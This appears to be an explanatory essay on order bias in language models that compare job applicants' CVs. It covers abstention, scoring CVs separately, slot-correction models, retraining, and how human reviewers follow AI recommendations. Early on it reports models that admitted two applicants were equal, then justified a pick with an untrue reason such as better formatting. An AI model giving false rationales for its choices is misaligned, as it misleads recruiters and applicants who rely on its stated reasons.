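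Each model had to justify its answer in a sentence or two. Castleman and colleagues read some of these justifications and found cases where a model acknowledged that the applicants were equally qualified and then picked one for an untrue reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. They don't report how often this happened. The model was in the same position as the shoppers with identical stockings, since any job-related difference it cited had to be false. Abstaining avoids the problem because "both applicants meet every requirement" can be true and is enough to explain the result.

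The study randomised the order of the résumés and doesn't report results by position, so it isn't clear whether the models would have abstained on the same pairs in the other order. When Llama 3.1 8B compared equally qualified male and female nurses, it picked the man 36% of the time and the woman 35%, so an overall preference for one gender can't account for many of its picks. Position is an obvious possible explanation, but race, wording and chance could all have contributed.

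### Warning the model about order

All three versions of the instructions in this study told the model not to favour the first candidate for being first. No version left this warning out, so the study can't show whether it helped. GPT-4 had a similar instruction on MT-Bench and still changed its verdict on about a third of the pairs when the order was swapped.

The three versions produced different rates of abstention. On equal pairs of software engineers, Gemma 3 12B abstained 37% of the time with the original wording and 89% with a version that people had rewritten. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 95% to 85%. The rewriting changed the whole prompt, so these differences can't be attributed to the warning. Still, they mean that an employer who relies on abstention should test its own wording.

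The four models tested by Roy and colleagues favoured the second candidate. A warning against favouring the first is wrong for such models and might strengthen their existing preference. The warning can also change the rationale without changing the pick, because a model given the warning may write that it considered both applicants equally, which the recruiter can't check from the text.

### Scoring each applicant alone

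If the model reads and scores one CV at a time, the pair has no order. This can reduce accuracy considerably, as it did for the experimental designs with planted flaws, but the loss depends on the model.

Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, used records from a recruitment platform to compare reading résumés together with scoring them separately. Each test contained one résumé that recruiters had approved for the job and 14 picked at random from the rest. GLM-4, a large commercial model, ranked the approved résumé first in 68% of tests when it read all 15 together and in 62% when it scored them separately. ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, ranked it first in 8% of tests when it read them together, barely above the 7% expected from guessing, and in 33% when it scored them separately.

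When a model scores candidates separately, each rationale explains one candidate's score rather than the choice between them. One text explains Reid's 82 out of 100, and the other explains Novak's 79. Neither text compares the candidates, so neither can make a false comparison. The only reason given for choosing Reid is her higher score, and the director has to work out from the two texts why she scored three points more. The difference may be random, since a second run could give Reid 80 and Novak 81. Scoring each CV several times would show whether the gap is larger than the usual variation.

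### More runs and more judges

Repeating a comparison in the same order and taking the majority verdict reduces chance variation, but it can increase the effect of order. Suppose Reid wins 90% of single runs when her CV comes first and 40% when it comes second. With five runs, she wins the majority 99% of the time when her CV comes first, but only 32% of the time when it comes second. The chance that the two orders produce different winners rises from 58% to 68%.

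The runs therefore need to cover different orders. For longer lists, Du and Liu describe an earlier method that shuffles the candidates several times and combines the resulting rankings. It improved rankings considerably in other recommendation tasks, but each shuffle means paying to run the model on all the résumés again.

Repeated runs also produce many rationales. Rather than publish the best-written one, the company would do better to count how often each merit appears when Reid wins from the first slot and when she wins from the second. If the model cites her experience in 19 of 20 wins from the first slot and 6 of 20 from the second, whether it cites that merit depends on order. The count still wouldn't show how much her experience affected the picks.

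Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of LLM judges, including a panel of 17 that compared answers from Chatbot Arena in both orders. That panel's majority verdict disagreed with the human label on 34% of the test items.

Their method estimates how risky each verdict is without using the human labels. It combines three signals: how undecided the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others would predict, and how much a change such as swapping the answers should shift the judges' probabilities. The majority was wrong on 20% of the half of the items with the lowest estimated risk, compared with 25% of the half where the votes agreed most closely.

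In one case, all 17 judges picked the same answer, but the human label favoured the other. The method marked this verdict for human review because its estimated sensitivity to order was among the highest in the data. The estimate comes from a model fitted to many items, not from counting the judges that changed their answer on this item when the order changed. Still, the case shows how data from both orders can give reason to doubt a unanimous verdict. Reading the rationales of 17 judges who agree would be more likely to remove that doubt.

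### Subtracting the effect of the slot

A company could also estimate how much a slot is worth to a judge and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each candidate a score s and each judge a slot term b. The log-odds that the judge picks candidate i over candidate j are then

- sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i comes first
- sᵢ − sⱼ − b when i comes second.

In the running example, Reid's odds of winning are 9 to 1 from the first slot and 2 to 3 from the second. Multiplying the two odds cancels the slot term, and the square root of the product gives her odds without it: √(9 × 2/3) = 2.45, or a 71% chance of winning. Averaging her win rates in the two orders gives only 65%. If the statistical model is right, averaging understates the judge's preference, because a strong slot effect pushes the win rates towards 100% and 0%, where the same difference between the candidates changes them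 less.

The method doesn't need every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named candidate comes first each time. Adding the three log-odds for the first-named candidates gives

(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b.

The scores cancel, leaving the slot term. A single comparison between Reid and Novak has no such loop, so the hospital would have to estimate b from the judge's other comparisons.

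Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of chatbot answers. To test the method, they kept mostly one order for each pair and swapped only 5%, then checked the resulting scores against human preferences. A fit that ignored order did much worse than it had on balanced data. The fit with slot terms stayed stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that chose only by position.

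The method was tested on 5 to 20 chatbots, each with many answers, so it corrected an overall ranking. An applicant who appears in one or two comparisons would have a very uncertain score. The model also assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every pair. That assumption fails for the judges that favoured the first of two strong résumés and the second of two weak ones, and a single b would correct some of their pairs in the wrong direction. Cai and colleagues list richer models of position as future work.

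The adjustment uses only the verdicts, so the written rationale can support the candidate who loses after adjustment. When Reid's CV comes second, the judge picks Novak 60% of the time. The adjusted result favours Reid, but the only rationale on file praises Novak. A company that published the adjusted result would need to explain that it is an estimate from many verdicts.

### Building a model that depends less on order

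Du and Liu changed an open model itself rather than correcting its output. They altered how it reads a list of résumés, then trained it on past matches between people and jobs. Most of the tokens in a résumé can no longer draw on the other résumés, and the model compares résumés through ten special tokens at the start of each one. It also encodes each résumé's position as if it came straight after the job description, so a résumé at the end of the list is no further from the job description than one at the start. During training, the letters that label the candidates vary at random, which discourages the model from preferring a particular letter.

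To measure the remaining position bias, the researchers moved the approved résumé through all 15 places and shuffled the labels. They scored each ranking by the reciprocal of the approved résumé's rank, which is 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. For a model with the same kind of training but none of the design changes, the average score differed by 0.208 between the best and worst places. With the changes, it differed by 0.014. The redesigned model was also more accurate, putting the approved résumé first in 80% of tests, up from 70%.

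The comparison also showed how easily the effect of a label can be mistaken for the effect of position. The model without the design changes seemed to do best when the approved résumé came first, but in that position it had always been labeled "A". Shuffling the labels removed the advantage of first place.

These are strong results, though the 14 other résumés were chosen at random and many were probably poor matches. The experiment didn't test choices between close finalists, where order matters most.

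By the two standards used here, the redesigned model corrects the choice best but helps least with the reasons, because it gives none. It ranks applicants by the probability it assigns to each label as the first token of its answer, and the system ignores any text after that. An employer could ask a chatbot to explain the ranking afterwards, but its explanation would be a guess about another model's choice.

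Du and Liu also tried using the bias instead of removing it. They sorted the résumés by a crude measure of how closely their wording matched the job description, so that likely matches came early, where many models favour them. This raised the small untrained model's average score from 0.228 to 0.386. However, an applicant who describes her work in unusual words tends to be placed later, at a disadvantage, and a rationale for choosing the winner need not mention this.

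Training can target the reasons more directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning whether or not a user had suggested an answer. This cut the influence of such suggestions by 86% on new tasks, and cut eight other biases by an average of 37%. Order was the exception, because swapping two answers still changed the model's pick 49% of the time, compared with 51% before the training and 48% after ordinary further training.

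Chua and colleagues suspect that the training didn't carry over because a change of order adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. An obvious follow-up for hiring would be to train a model on pairs of CVs in both orders, with the same reasoning for each order, but nobody seems to have tried this. Even if the model then gave the same reasons in both orders, those reasons could still be wrong.

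### What a recruiter can see

A recruiter with one verdict and one rationale can check the cited merits against both CVs, but she can't tell whether the same candidate would have won if the CVs had been in the opposite order. If she knows which CV came first and which position the model usually favors, she can estimate how likely that is, but the rationale doesn't help her make the estimate.

A record of both verdicts would show her which winners changed with the order. By comparing the two rationales, she could also find the facts that the model treated differently, such as Novak's four years on the wards. She would then have to weigh those facts herself.

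Reviewers might not make good use of such a record, because people tend to go along with recommendations, as Wilson, Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They gave 528 people four minutes at a time to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two white and two from another racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. Each participant chose once without help and then saw simulated AI recommendations, one set even-handed and two that favoured the same racial group, mildly or strongly.

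Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the recommendations for high-status jobs went only to white applicants, 90% of participants' selections had a white majority, compared with 9% when they went only to non-white applicants. With milder bias, the researchers found no significant difference between participants' selection rates and the recommendation rates.

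Having a low opinion of the recommendations only partly protected participants from their influence. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the recommendations went entirely against those applicants.

The experiment made the applicants equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse applicant, and some may have used it to break a tie. This makes the result more relevant to order, which also matters most between close candidates. But the participants came from an online panel, and most had little or no hiring experience. The experiment also tested racial bias, and a bias toward one slot would be harder to notice because a reviewer who sees only the winners would see no pattern in them.

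Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people can't adequately identify and mitigate such biases. This conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment, which hid its purpose from participants and didn't ask them to look for bias. A recruiter who knew that her model leaned towards one slot might do better.

Wilson and colleagues showed reviewers only one set of recommendations at a time. Giving reviewers two conflicting verdicts, each with its rationale, would test whether seeing both helps. They might go back to the CVs, or they might accept whichever verdict they read first.
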